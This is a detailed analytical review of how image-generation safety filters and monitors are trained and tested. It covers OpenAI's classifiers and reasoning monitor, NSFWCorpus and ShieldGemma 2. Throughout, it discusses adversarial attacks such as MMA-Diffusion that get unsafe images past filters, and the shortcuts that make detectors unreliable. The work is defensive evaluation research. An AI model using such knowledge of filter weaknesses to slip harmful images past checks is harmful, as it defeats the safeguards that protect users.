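Cut-and-paste data raised the number of images caught from 31 to 41, but the gain is less certain than it looks because OpenAI does not say whether the new version missed any images that the old one had caught. If it gained ten and lost none, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 500 times. If it gained 20 and lost ten, it would occur about once in ten times. On the other sets the new data made little difference, except for a rise of 2.5 points in AUC on alpha. This is roughly the result to expect from data that trains the detector to find small regions. The data contained no new kinds of racy content, because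 OpenAI deliberately pasted in images that an existing classifier already recognised. Bypassed outputs, by contrast, are images that the existing filter got wrong.

Taking the highest of three crops' scores can only raise a picture's score, so some safe pictures should cross the threshold and become false positives. Yet the eval1 figures are identical with and without the extra crops, most likely because eval1 consists of square pictures, for which all three crops are the same. In that case, the table doesn't show how many false positives cropping adds. If each crop of a safe wide picture independently had a 10.4% chance of a false positive, the picture would have a 28% chance. The crops overlap, so the real figure should be lower.

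OpenAI gives no false positive rate for alpha, but its two tables together imply a lower limit. When the curve that defines the AUC has its usual bowed shape, the AUC is at least the average of the true positive rate and the share of safe images passed. If both tables use the same alpha images, a true positive rate of 92.5% and an AUC of 0.851 mean that the false positive rate must be at least 22%. The classifier would have caught most racy images from early users but also flagged more than a fifth of the safe ones. OpenAI does not say what threshold it used in the finished product.

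Besides blocking a flagged image, the system could rerun the prompt and use the classifier to steer the generator away from racy results. OpenAI reports that unintended racy or borderline images fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI generally scored such tests with output classifiers. If it used the racy classifier here, the 0.7% is probably too low, because steering can lower an image's score without making the image harmless.

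### Harmful outputs from early testing

Before launch, OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of users and found that it produced harmful images "in a few edge cases", such as nudity in a medical setting. OpenAI used these examples to improve the system. That resembles training on bypassed outputs, but "improve" could also mean a longer blocklist or a clearer policy. OpenAI is more specific about images of public figures, for which the early data led to more refusals, a longer blocklist and a new output classifier. OpenAI does not say anywhere in the card that it used the harmful images as positives for the racy classifier.

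### From a score to a reasoning monitor

OpenAI later replaced DALL·E 3 with a generator built into its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), that generator benefits from existing safeguards and from lessons learned with DALL·E. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes its safeguards as having the same foundations as those of Images 1.5.

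In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, the checks come in this order:

1. A language model checks the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI calls a monitor, checks all text and images on their way into the generator.
3. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

The monitor is a model for text and images that OpenAI trained to reason about the purpose of a prompt and about OpenAI's content policies. Such a model can in principle apply several policies and consider context, for example to tell a medical diagram from pornography, whereas the 2023 classifier only scored a picture for one kind of content. OpenAI publishes no separate accuracy figures for the monitor, but reports that when tested on a set of images for the biological-risk policy, its recall (the true positive rate)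 and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's text systems.

OpenAI writes that it improved the safety classifier, the policies and the rest of the system "with new training to address the feedback we've collected". That feedback may include unsafe images that got past the filters. It may also include complaints about harmless images that the monitor blocked, which would supply negative examples. OpenAI does not say in the card that it used the missed images as positive examples for the monitor, so the card is not evidence for or against this kind of training.

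OpenAI says a little more about its separate moderation model. It describes a repeating loop of real-world data with identifying details removed, expert labelling, synthetic examples and active learning, in which the current model helps select the examples that people label next. Such a loop could easily find examples that the current model gets wrong. But the accuracy figures in OpenAI's document are for text only, so they don't show how the loop affects performance on images.

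### What the ChatGPT Images 2.5 figures measure

OpenAI tested two versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts it had written to provoke forbidden images. It ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. The final column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Generator | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Shown, as a share of blocked plus shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
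| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |

The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which ignores the prompts on which two systems had the same outcome and checks whether the remaining prompts favour one system more than chance would explain. The rise in safe images and the fall in blocked requests were significant for both versions. The clearest change is therefore that hostile prompts more often produced a harmless image, which suggests an improvement in the generator at least as much as in the monitor.

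The last column describes the whole system, so it is not the detector's miss rate. "Blocked" includes requests that the system refused before generating an image. If OpenAI had tried 10,000 prompts on Sunburst, the system would have blocked 2,190 and shown 109 unsafe images. If every block had come from the detector, which checks finished images, it would have missed 109 of 2,299 unsafe images, or 4.7%. If 1,900 of the blocks had come earlier, the detector would have seen only 399 unsafe images and missed 27% of them. The published figures fit either case. They also do not show how many of the blocked requests would have produced a harmless image, or how often the system blocks ordinary users.

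An automated judge gave the verdicts, and OpenAI warns that the judge may make mistakes. If 1% of the pictures it labeled safe were unsafe, Sunburst's rate would be 1.86% instead of 1.09%.

The results for single policies are based on very few images. Unsafe sexual images fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst, and extremist ones fell from 2.56% to zero. The smallest samples that fit the published percentages are 193 prompts for sexual content and 39 for extremism. With samples of that size, the number of unsafe images would have fallen from four to one for sexual content and from one to none for extremism.

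OpenAI has since released Images 2.6. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on the launch, reports that OpenAI tested the system on 3,077 difficult prompts. The system showed unsafe images for 1.72% of them with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. The overall differences from Images 2.5 were again not significant. The new version also makes short animations, which can break a rule through movement or frame order even when every frame is acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are still hard to detect.

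If the September test also had about 3,000 prompts, Images 2.5 Sunburst failed on about 33 and Images 2.0 on about 49. That difference can be non-significant under McNemar's test only if both models failed on no more than about 11 of the same prompts. Most of Sunburst's failures would then have been on prompts that Images 2.0 had handled. Some of this is chance, since a generator produces a different image each time, but a developer who had trained only on Images 2.0's failures would still have had few examples of the prompts on which Sunburst failed.

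### How a fixed test set wears out

OpenAI notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts. A fixed set is convenient because successive versions can be tested on the same prompts, but the test is no longer fair once the developer trains on the failures it reveals.

Suppose that a system fails on 2% of all the hostile prompts that people might write, and on 60 of the 3,000 in its test set. The developer adds the 60 unsafe images to the detector's training data. The retrained detector might learn something general about what those images have in common, or it might learn to recognise nothing new except those 60 images and close copies of them. In either case the failure rate on the old test set would be 0%, but in the second case the system would still fail on about 60 of 3,000 new prompts.

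Running the old system alongside the new one does not solve the problem. In this example, the two systems differ on 60 prompts, and the new one does better on all of them. The developer chose those 60 for training because the old system had failed on them, so the improvement would be highly significant under McNemar's test even for the detector that had learned nothing general.

A test set can become less reliable even if no detector is trained on it. If a developer compares ten candidate detectors on the same 3,000 prompts and keeps the best, the choice depends partly on luck. With ten equally good candidates, each with a true failure rate of 2% and independent errors, the best would be expected to score about 1.6%. The same problem could affect hard64 if OpenAI used it to choose among the steps in its table. OpenAI also studied requests from a trial with early users to design its safeguards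 for public figures, then tested the safeguards on 500 prompts from the same trial. It found public figures in about 0.7% of cases, but does not say whether it had kept those prompts out of the design work.

OpenAI likewise does not say whether failures on its 2026 test set went into the feedback that it trains on. If they did, OpenAI can still use the set to check that old failures have not come back, but it would need held-out attacks to estimate how the system handles new ones.

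Newly searched attacks can rank models differently from OpenAI's fixed test set. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that security researchers at White Circle got nudity past the safeguards in 7.8% of attempts on Images 2.5 Flare and 3.3% on its predecessor. On OpenAI's set, Flare had the lower rate for sexual content, 1.04% against 2.07%. White Circle counted an attempt as successful if any of three images broke the rules, and did not establish why the newer model did worse, so the reversal does not prove that OpenAI's set had lost its value as a test.

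## NSFWCorpus, a million-pair dataset with attack outputs among the positives

OpenAI does not say whether it trains its image detectors on pictures that earlier ones missed, but Muneer and Woo (2025) describe their detector's training data in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*. They built NSFWCorpus (NSFW means "not safe for work"), a dataset of a million prompts, each paired with an image. Half the pairs are labeled "unsafe", including 20,000 that they altered with a published attack. They report that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against older filters and less than 4% of the time against a detector trained on the new data. This is the closest published case to training on images that got past a filter. But the comparison with the older filters is unsound, and the two halves of the dataset differ in more than harm.

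### Where the million pairs came from

| Label | Source of the images | Pairs | Share of its half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | DiffusionDB, a collection of generated images | 400,000 | 80% |
| Safe | COCO, a collection of captioned photographs | 100,000 | 20% |
| Unsafe | SDXL Lightning | 180,000 | 36% |
| Unsafe | SDXL Turbo | 300,000 | 60% |
| Unsafe | Pairs altered with an attack | 20,000 | 4% |

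SDXL Lightning and SDXL Turbo are fast versions of SDXL, a later generator in the openly available Stable Diffusion family. For the Lightning images, Muneer and Woo combined words from a list of 1,599 offensive terms into sentences and had a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write an image description from each sentence. They gave the descriptions to SDXL Lightning with its filters switched off. For the Turbo images, they used unsafe sentences collected from the web.

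Muneer and Woo made the last 20,000 pairs by picking prompts and images at random from the unsafe pool and altering them with MMA-Diffusion, an attack that can change both the wording of a prompt and the pixels of an image. Yang, Gao and colleagues had published the attack a year earlier in *MMA-Diffusion* (2024). Muneer and Woo do not say how many of the 20,000 pairs have altered pixels and how many have only an altered prompt.

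The paper does not show that any of the unsafe images got past a filter. The filters were off for 480,000 of them, and Muneer and Woo do not report running the other 20,000 through one. They also do not mention a judge, so an image apparently counts as unsafe because its prompt did. Their word list includes insults about disability, religion and politics, and a prompt containing an insult may produce an inoffensive picture. OpenAI had already found that labels copied from prompts hurt its racy-image classifier.

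The clearest examples of images that got past a filter may be in the dataset's safe half. For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million images from a public chat server where users typed prompts to a bot running Stable Diffusion version 1. The server banned unsafe images and the generator's built-in filter blurred them, but Wang and colleagues still found some that both the filter and the moderators had missed. They gave every image a score so that other researchers could remove these, but a threshold of 0.5 on that score caught only about 30% of them. Muneer and Woo do not say whether they used the scores. Any unsafe image left among their 400,000 is labelled "safe", so training penalises the detector for flagging it.

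### A detector that reads the prompt with the picture

Muneer and Woo argue that separate filters for prompts and images miss the relation between the two, so their detector takes both at once:

1. CLIP's two encoders turn the prompt into one set of vectors (lists of numbers) and the image into another.
2. The detector computes a query from each prompt vector, and a key and a value from each image vector.
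3. It compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights, softmax( *QK*ᵀ / √*d* ), where *Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys and *d* is the length of a vector. The weights for each query add up to 1.
4. For each query, it averages the image values using those weights. This step is *cross-attention*, and it lets each part of the prompt draw on the parts of the image that are most relevant to it.
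5. It adds the prompt vectors to the result, and a final layer classifies the pair as safe or unsafe.

In principle, the word "shot" could draw on the image region that shows a basketball or the one that shows a gun, and the verdict would change accordingly. But step 5 also passes the prompt directly to the final layer, so the detector can base its verdict largely on the wording. Learning to do this is risky because prompt-side attacks work by making the wording misleading.

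### Accuracy on human-written prompts

Muneer and Woo compare their detector with four others: Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, the CLIP-based detector Q16, a further-trained version of Q16, and a "multi-headed" classifier with a separate output for each of five kinds of unsafe content. They report testing their own detector on human-written prompts. The last two columns below follow from the published figures. If *r* is the true positive rate and *p* is precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe), the share of unsafe images in the test set is (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2*r* + *r*/*p*).

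| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate (calculated) | Unsafe share of test set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 75.57% | 59.65% | 52.25% | 15% | 29% |
| Q16 | 70.79% | 49.10% | 73.01% | 30% | 28% |
| Q16 with further training | 88.66% | 77.67% | 83.18% | 9% | 28% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 90.87% | 87.87% | 78.58% | 4% | 28% |
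| Muneer and Woo's detector | 92.31% | 85.24% | 92.89% | 8% | 33% |

The new detector catches 93% of unsafe images, compared with 79% for the multi-headed classifier, but it also wrongly flags about twice as many safe ones. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, so it is hard to say how much better the new detector ranks images without an AUC for each.

The calculated shares of unsafe images also suggest that the new detector was tested on a different set of images from the other four. The difference in shares would hardly affect accuracy by itself, but one set may contain easier images, and that could explain a lead of only 1.4 points.

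### The attack results

Muneer and Woo also report attack success rates. Each cell in the table below gives the rate for one try, then for four tries. I2P is a set of prompts written by people. Greedy, Genetic and QF-PGD are three versions of an earlier attack that changes only the prompt.

| Attack | Q16 | Multi-headed classifier | Stable Diffusion checker | Muneer and Woo's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
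| I2P | 8.24% / 9.60% | 4.48% / 5.97% | 3.30% / 6.31% | 2.34% / 3.38% |
| Greedy | 1.15% / 3.20% | 0.67% / 1.88% | 0.70% / 1.92% | 1.13% / 0.21% |
| Genetic | 0.57% / 1.57% | 1.26% / 3.44% | 0.75% / 2.08% | 0.15% / 0.11% |
| QF-PGD | 0.78% / 2.24% | 0.46% / 1.54% | 0.51% / 1.63% | 0.31% / 2.29% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.23% / 84.90% | 75.10% / 84.80% | 54.20% / 80.40% | 2.22% / 3.78% |

The paper's most striking result is in the bottom row, where MMA-Diffusion's success rate with four tries falls from 80–85% under the older filters to 3.78% under the new detector. But Muneer and Woo made their altered training pairs with MMA-Diffusion, so this row shows at most that a detector can learn to catch an attack it was trained on. The result would look the same whether the detector had learned to recognise nudity or only the marks that MMA-Diffusion leaves.

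Results are mixed on the attacks in the other rows, which are held out in the sense that none appears in the training data as Muneer and Woo describe it. On QF-PGD, the new detector's four-try rate of 2.29% is slightly worse than all three older figures. On Greedy and Genetic, its four-try rates are much lower than the older ones, though on Greedy its one-try rate is higher than two of the three older figures. All of these attacks work through the prompt, so the paper contains no test of a held-out attack that alters pixels.

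Some of the new detector's figures also conflict with the usual definition of success in several tries. *CIPHER (2026)*, a project that reproduces published attacks in code, counts a prompt as successful if at least one try succeeds. Under that rule, extra tries can't lower the attack success rate, yet the new detector's reported rate falls from 1.13% for one try to 0.21% for four on Greedy, and from 0.15% to 0.11% on Genetic. The four-try rate also can't exceed four times the average one-try rate. On QF-PGD, the one-try rate is 0.31%, so the four-try rate should be at most 1.24%, but the reported rate is 2.29%.

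Muneer and Woo describe the two measures as relating to one prompt and to four prompts "in a single attack", so they may have counted differently. Requiring all four tries to succeed would explain why Greedy and Genetic have lower rates for four tries than for one, but the other three rows have higher rates for four. Using separate samples for the two measures could also produce a lower rate for four tries when successes are rare. Either way, differences of a percentage point or two in this column are not reliable.

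### What the older filters' figures really measure

The older filters' rates have a larger problem. In the supplement to *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang and colleagues report results for the same attacks on a weak open-source generator, with either one or 25 images per prompt. All 12 of their one-try figures for I2P, Greedy, Genetic and QF-PGD are identical to Muneer and Woo's figures for the older filters. Muneer and Woo's 12 four-try figures equal the 25-try figures multiplied by 4/25, give or take the last digit. For Q16 on QF-PGD, for example, 14.00% × 4/25 = 2.24%. Muneer and Woo do not say where their figures come from, but 24 matches can hardly be a coincidence.

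In those experiments, Yang and colleagues used Q16, the multi-headed classifier and the Stable Diffusion checker to evaluate attacks, not to block images. An attack succeeded if the prompt passed a simple filter for forbidden words and the detector flagged at least one of the images as unsafe. A high success rate therefore means that the detector caught the images, whereas in a comparison of filters it should mean that the detector missed them.

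The same seems to be true of the MMA-Diffusion row. The average of 84.90%, 84.80% and 80.40% is 83.37%, which is the average Yang and colleagues report for their attack on Stable Diffusion with the same three judges. If the figures come from there, the paper's headline comparison does not show that any rate fell, because it compares the share of prompts on which the old detectors caught an image with the share on which the new one missed an image.

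Yang and colleagues did test the three detectors as real filters in a smaller image-editing experiment with human judges. Given four tries, the attack got unsafe pictures past the Stable Diffusion checker 85.48% of the time, the multi-headed classifier 29.09% and Q16 20.00%. They had aimed the pixel changes at the Stable Diffusion checker, which probably explains why it did so much worse. The 3.78% could still be a real improvement on these figures, but the task and the images may have been different.

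Multiplying by 4/25 also underestimates the four-try success rate, because repeated tries on the same prompt bring diminishing returns. For Q16 on I2P, the one-try rate is 8.24% and the 25-try rate is 60.00%, so multiplying gives 9.60%. If tries on a given prompt are independent, the four-try rate must lie between about 14.7% (on the straight line between those two points) and 29.1% (if every prompt were equally likely to succeed). For QF-PGD, the corrected ranges are 2.4–3.1% for Q16, 1.6–1.8% for the multi-headed classifier and 1.7–2.0% for the Stable Diffusion checker. The new detector's 2.29% is still below the range for Q16 and above the other two.

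### Why low starting rates hide the detector

Even with sound baselines, rates this low would be little evidence of how well a detector works. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 attack prompts and 20 lead to an unsafe image. The attack success rate is 2% with no detector and 1% with a detector that misses half of all unsafe images. Both rates look excellent because the attack rarely produces an unsafe image for a detector to catch.

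Yang and colleagues mention that the weak generator follows prompts less faithfully and produces lower-resolution images, which makes the attacks less successful. According to the older detectors, QF-PGD produced an unsafe image with that generator within four tries for roughly 2% of prompts. Muneer and Woo do not name the generator or the judge for the test in which they report a 2.29% success rate. If they tested their detector on similar images, that rate would mean it stopped almost none of the unsafe ones, but if they used a stronger generator, on which QF-PGD worked more often, it could mean the detector stopped most of them.

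The gap between 1.54% and 2.29% could also easily be due to chance, since with 1,000 prompts it is 15 successes against 23. The older detectors are also unreliable for determining whether an attack has worked. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the Stable Diffusion checker and the multi-headed classifier agreed with people least often.

A more useful test would measure the share of human-confirmed unsafe images that the detector flags. It would also measure false positives at the same threshold, because a detector that blocks every image reduces any attack's success rate to zero.

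### Markers that separate the two halves

The attack leaves an obvious marker in the training data. Altered pairs make up 4% of the positives and, as Muneer and Woo describe the dataset, none of the negatives, so the detector can learn that this kind of alteration always means "unsafe", whatever the picture shows. This rule is almost useless on the rest of the data, but it would work perfectly on the images that MMA-Diffusion alters.

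The generator is a much bigger marker of whether an image is safe or unsafe. The safe images are either photographs or DiffusionDB images, which come from Stable Diffusion version 1. Every unsafe image comes from a version of SDXL, so a network that could recognize SDXL's output could separate the two classes without using what the images show.

To see how well that would work, imagine a detector that has learned only to give a high score to images with a certain marker and a low score to all others. Let *a* be the share of unsafe test images that have the marker, and *b* the share of safe ones. If one picks an unsafe and a safe image at random, the unsafe one scores higher with probability *a*(1 − *b*), and the two tie with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Ties count half, so

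AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[ *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ] = ½ + ( *a* − *b* ) / 2.

| Marker | Test set | *a* | *b* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by SDXL | Random part of NSFWCorpus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Made by SDXL | Everything from Stable Diffusion version 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Made by SDXL | Everything from SDXL Turbo | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Made by SDXL | Unsafe images from version 1, safe ones from SDXL Turbo | 0 | 1 | 0 |
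| Altered by the attack | Random part of NSFWCorpus | 0.04 | 0 | 0.52 |

Muneer and Woo set aside 30% of the dataset for validation. On a random 30%, a detector could get a perfect score by recognizing which model generated each image, without detecting harm. It would then block every image from SDXL Turbo, including harmless ones such as a bowl of fruit, and none from Stable Diffusion version 1.

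The prompts' writing style is another possible shortcut. Wang and colleagues found that DiffusionDB's users often added artists' names and phrases such as "highly detailed" or "intricate", while COCO's captions are plain descriptions of photographs. On the unsafe side, a language model wrote the Lightning prompts, and the Turbo prompts came from the web. The detector could do well by recognising these styles, whatever the prompt meant or the picture showed, and step 5 of its design gives it direct access to the wording.

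The dataset's design allows the detector to use these shortcuts, but the paper does not test whether it does. The best evidence against it is the accuracy table, because Muneer and Woo tested on human-written prompts rather than a random part of their own dataset. If a single generator made all the images in that test, a detector that relied only on generator identity could not have caught 93% of the unsafe images while flagging 8% of the safe ones. But they do not say which generator they used for the test or where the safe images came from.

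### Controls that would settle it

The simplest checks need no retraining. They show the finished detector combinations of content and marker that its training data lacked:

| Images | If the detector recognises harm | If it relies on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pictures from SDXL Turbo | Flags few | Flags nearly all |
| Unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion version 1 | Flags most | Flags few |
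| Harmless pictures from version 1, altered with MMA-Diffusion | Flags few | Flags many |

The last row would become a four-cell test, varying harm and the attack's alteration separately, if it also included unaltered harmless pictures and both altered and unaltered unsafe ones. All of these checks should use prompts in each of the dataset's writing styles, because a detector's use of a shortcut in the text could otherwise hide its use of one in the image. A researcher could also keep the image and replace its prompt with a neutral one. If the verdict on a plainly violent picture changed, the detector would be relying too much on the words.

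To remove the markers, Muneer and Woo could add matched negatives, as OpenAI did for its pasted images. They could run some of their 500,000 safe prompts through SDXL Lightning and SDXL Turbo, in the same proportions as the unsafe images, and alter 4% of the resulting pairs with MMA-Diffusion. The language model could also write harmless descriptions from a list of ordinary words, so that its style appeared in both the safe and unsafe examples. Muneer and Woo come close to suggesting matched negatives when they list as a limitation that the safe examples should match the unsafe contexts better. They mention only COCO, although DiffusionDB supplies four fifths of the safe images.

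The paper does not test the same detector trained without the 20,000 altered pairs. The new detector also differs from the older ones in its architecture, its use of prompts and its 980,000 other training pairs, any of which could explain a better result. The dataset could be used to train a second version with 20,000 unaltered unsafe pairs in place of the altered ones. Since both versions would train on the same amount of data, the difference between them on MMA-Diffusion, QF-PGD and a held-out pixel-side attack would be due to the attack outputs.

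## ShieldGemma 2, trained on cases an earlier classifier got wrong

*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's detector of the same name and compares versions trained with and without a set of deliberately difficult images, a comparison that is missing for NSFWCorpus. The difficult images come from prompts that an earlier text classifier misjudged, either by passing a harmful prompt or by flagging a harmless one, and not from attacks. Adding them mainly reduced false alarms, although the only test that shows this used images from Google's own pipeline.

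ShieldGemma 2 is a further-trained version of Gemma 3, a small open vision-language model. It takes an image and a written policy, and answers "Yes" if the image violates the policy or "No" if it doesn't. Google trained it on three policies, which cover explicit sexual acts, content that encourages dangerous activities such as building explosives, and gratuitous violence or gore. If *p* is the probability the model gives to "Yes" and *q* the probability it gives to "No", the score is

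( *p*^(1/*T*) + *α* ) / ( *p*^(1/*T*) + *q*^(1/*T*) + 2*α* ).

Raising *T* or *α* moves scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, an image with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2 scores 0.75. The user chooses the threshold.

### Errors in both directions

Zeng and colleagues call their method borderline adversarial data generation. It has four steps:

1. They write image prompts meant to make ShieldGemma 1 err. ShieldGemma 1 is a text classifier from 2024, so it judges the words and never sees a picture.
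2. A much larger rater, based on Google's Gemini, judges the same prompts. Where the two disagree, they count ShieldGemma 1 as wrong.
3. An image generator turns the prompts into pictures.
4. Gemini 2 Flash supplies the training labels. It works from the written policy and a few examples, and breaks each decision into smaller questions.

A harmful prompt that ShieldGemma 1 fails to flag is much like a successful attack on a prompt filter. If Gemini then classifies the image generated from that prompt as harmful, the image is close to one that got past a safety filter, except that no image filter has checked it.

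A collection of images that got past a filter cannot include examples of the opposite error, in which the filter wrongly blocks a safe prompt, because a blocked prompt produces no image. If a classifier blocks a request for a picture of a film crew shooting a battle scene, for example, Google's method generates the picture anyway. If Gemini labels the picture harmless, it becomes a *hard negative*, a safe example that a classifier is likely to flag.

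The same process makes both kinds of image, so the hard negatives also work as matched negatives, which NSFWCorpus lacked. The match would be poor if one kind of error were much more common than the other. Zeng and colleagues do not give the proportions or the total number of images.

A prompt that is hard for a text classifier to judge may produce a picture that is easy to judge. The words "killer whale" might confuse ShieldGemma 1, but a picture of a whale is easy to recognise as harmless. Stage blood is difficult in both text and images. ShieldGemma 1 was also poorly suited to judging violence. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), its developers targeted hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment, and raters had marked only 70 of their 4,500 test examples as violent. Some of its mistakes on violent prompts may be ones that no competent image detector would make.

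For ShieldGemma 1, Google chose training examples by uncertainty. It ran an untuned Gemma model over about 134,000 texts and favoured those with a probability of violation near 0.5. This method finds doubtful cases, but a filter's worst misses are harmful examples that it confidently scores as safe, so Google also kept some high-confidence examples. Selecting examples that the classifier got wrong finds these confident mistakes directly, but it requires a second judgment that is more accurate than the classifier's.

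### The rest of the training data

To make most of the synthetic images, Google built branching lists of topics, settings, regions, groups of people and artistic styles for each policy. A generator combined entries from these lists into prompts, which Google's Imagen models used to produce about 10,000 images per policy.

Another 120,000 images came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. Google ran a text classifier over the captions of a random sample, kept images whose probability of a violation exceeded 0.1 in at least one category, and picked the 120,000 at random from those. Google used the captions only to select images, whereas OpenAI's first labels for DALL·E 3 came from the text that went with each image. A harmless image with a lurid caption could therefore still get the right label, but this method left out harmful images with bland captions.

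A threshold of 0.1 is low, so most of the web images are probably harmless. If they are, the model could learn to predict the label from whether an image is a photograph or generated. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many images of each kind were positives.

### What the difficult images added

Zeng and colleagues compared the two versions of the detector on about 500 generated images per policy. Violating images made up 39% of the set for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence. The last two columns below are calculated from these shares and the paper's figures.

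| Policy | Difficult images in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | No | 85.9% | 91.4% | 88.6 | about 29 | about 17 |
| Sexual | Yes | 87.6% | 89.7% | 88.6 | about 25 | about 20 |
| Dangerous | No | 91.8% | 90.9% | 91.3 | about 27 | about 30 |
| Dangerous | Yes | 95.6% | 91.9% | 93.7 | about 14 | about 27 |
| Violence | No | 76.1% | 89.6% | 82.3 | about 45 | about 17 |
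| Violence | Yes | 80.3% | 90.4% | 85.0 | about 35 | about 15 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It rose by 2.4 points for dangerous content and 2.7 for violence, and did not change for sexual content. (The paper's text gives 2.6% for dangerous content. That is correct as a share of 93.7, but the 2.7% beside it is a difference in points, so the text either mixes two measures or contains a slip.)

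Across the three policies, false alarms fell from about 101 to 74, while misses fell by only one or two. Hard negatives would have this effect, but we can't be sure they caused it without knowing the proportions of false alarms and misses among the added training cases. A developer who added only misses would have less reason to expect fewer false alarms.

The improvement is larger in practice than it looks from F1. Two thirds of the images in the dangerous-content test were violations, which keeps precision high even for a detector that flags many harmless images. The false positive rate fell from about 16% to 9%. On a service where nearly every image is harmless, that would almost halve the number of images wrongly blocked.

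A different threshold could explain the result for sexual content, where precision rose and recall fell by almost the same amount. It cannot explain the other two results, because raising a threshold never increases recall and lowering it never removes false alarms. But Zeng and colleagues report using "optimal thresholds" for ShieldGemma 2. If they chose these on the test images, all the scores are slightly too high. Without a tuned threshold, F1 was 0.8% lower.

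Chance is harder to rule out, because the odds depend on how many false alarms the two versions had in common. For dangerous content, the number of false alarms fell by about 13. If the old version had also made every false alarm the new one made, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 4,000 times. If the two versions had no false alarms in common, chance would produce it about once in 16 times. For violence, the corresponding figures are about once in 500 and once in three. The true odds are probably somewhere in between, since both versions started from the same model and shared most of their training data.

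It is also unclear whether the images helped because they were difficult or because there were more of them. Zeng and colleagues do not report a test that replaced the difficult images with the same number of ordinary synthetic ones. For dangerous content, training without the difficult images had already raised F1 from 84.2, the score of untuned Gemma 3, to 91.3. But for violence, where untuned Gemma 3 scored 80.1, the difficult images supplied more than half of the total improvement.

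### How the detector does on other people's images

Google's own pipeline produced the 500 images per policy through the same sequence of topic lists, prompts and image generation as the training data. The results therefore show that training on the difficult images helped with similar images, but they do not show whether it would help with images from another generator or with an attack.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the finished detector on 603 images from UnsafeBench, an outside benchmark of real and generated images, after relabelling them under Google's policies. They did not test the version trained without the difficult images for comparison, so these results don't show what those images contributed.

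For sexual content, the detector's F1 was 64.2, well below its 88.6 on Google's own images but above the 57.1 of GPT-4o mini, the best of the other models. The drop does not necessarily mean that the detector did worse, because relabelling removed many positives, which lowers precision. If roughly 8% of the images were violations, the detector would have an F1 of about 64 with the same error rates as on Google's own images.

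On dangerous content, however, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 11.3% of the harmless images, compared with 6.2% for untuned Gemma 3. This was the policy on which training with the difficult images had removed most false alarms in Google's own test. ShieldGemma 2 caught every violation and Gemma 3 caught 80%, but that difference could be a single image, since 80% is consistent with a set of only five violations. On violence, ShieldGemma 2 had a much lower false positive rate than Gemma 3, at 4.1% compared with 42.7%.

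Two tests by other researchers went beyond Google's policies. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states submitted generated images they considered harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5% of them as safe. It flagged 51% of the images participants had marked as violent and 50% of those marked as stereotypes, a category none of its policies covers. Its results were therefore only weakly related to the harm people saw. It also passed 85% of the images marked sexually explicit. Participants may have understood "explicit" more broadly than Google did, because the example they saw in training was a suggestive picture of a partly clothed woman.

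*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of hazardous procedures. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of 500 harmful images and 5.5% of 200 harmless ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an image was harmful. Zeng and colleagues had listed harm that depends on text inside an image as out of scope, and several of the benchmark's categories, such as fraud, fall outside the three policies. Training on an earlier classifier's errors helps a detector judge borderline images under existing policies, but it does not teach the detector to recognize harms that neither the policies nor the prompt writers had considered.

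### Labels from a larger model

Google used Gemini's verdicts to decide which prompts counted as errors, and also used Gemini to label the images. Google said it wanted to close the gap between Gemini and the much smaller detector. A detector trained this way will tend to repeat Gemini's mistakes, just as OpenAI's racy-image classifier was liable to repeat those of Microsoft's service.

Searching for disagreements makes this worse, because it collects the rater's mistakes along with the classifier's. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 prompts, in which a rater labels 95% correctly and errs independently of the classifier.

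| Classifier's accuracy | Classifier wrong, rater right | Rater wrong, classifier right | Share of disagreements where the rater is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 90% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

The rater is wrong about 5% of all prompts, but even with the weakest classifier, it is wrong about 17% of those the method would select. As the classifier improves, a smaller share of its apparent errors are real, so a developer who repeated the process with each new detector would need a better rater every time.

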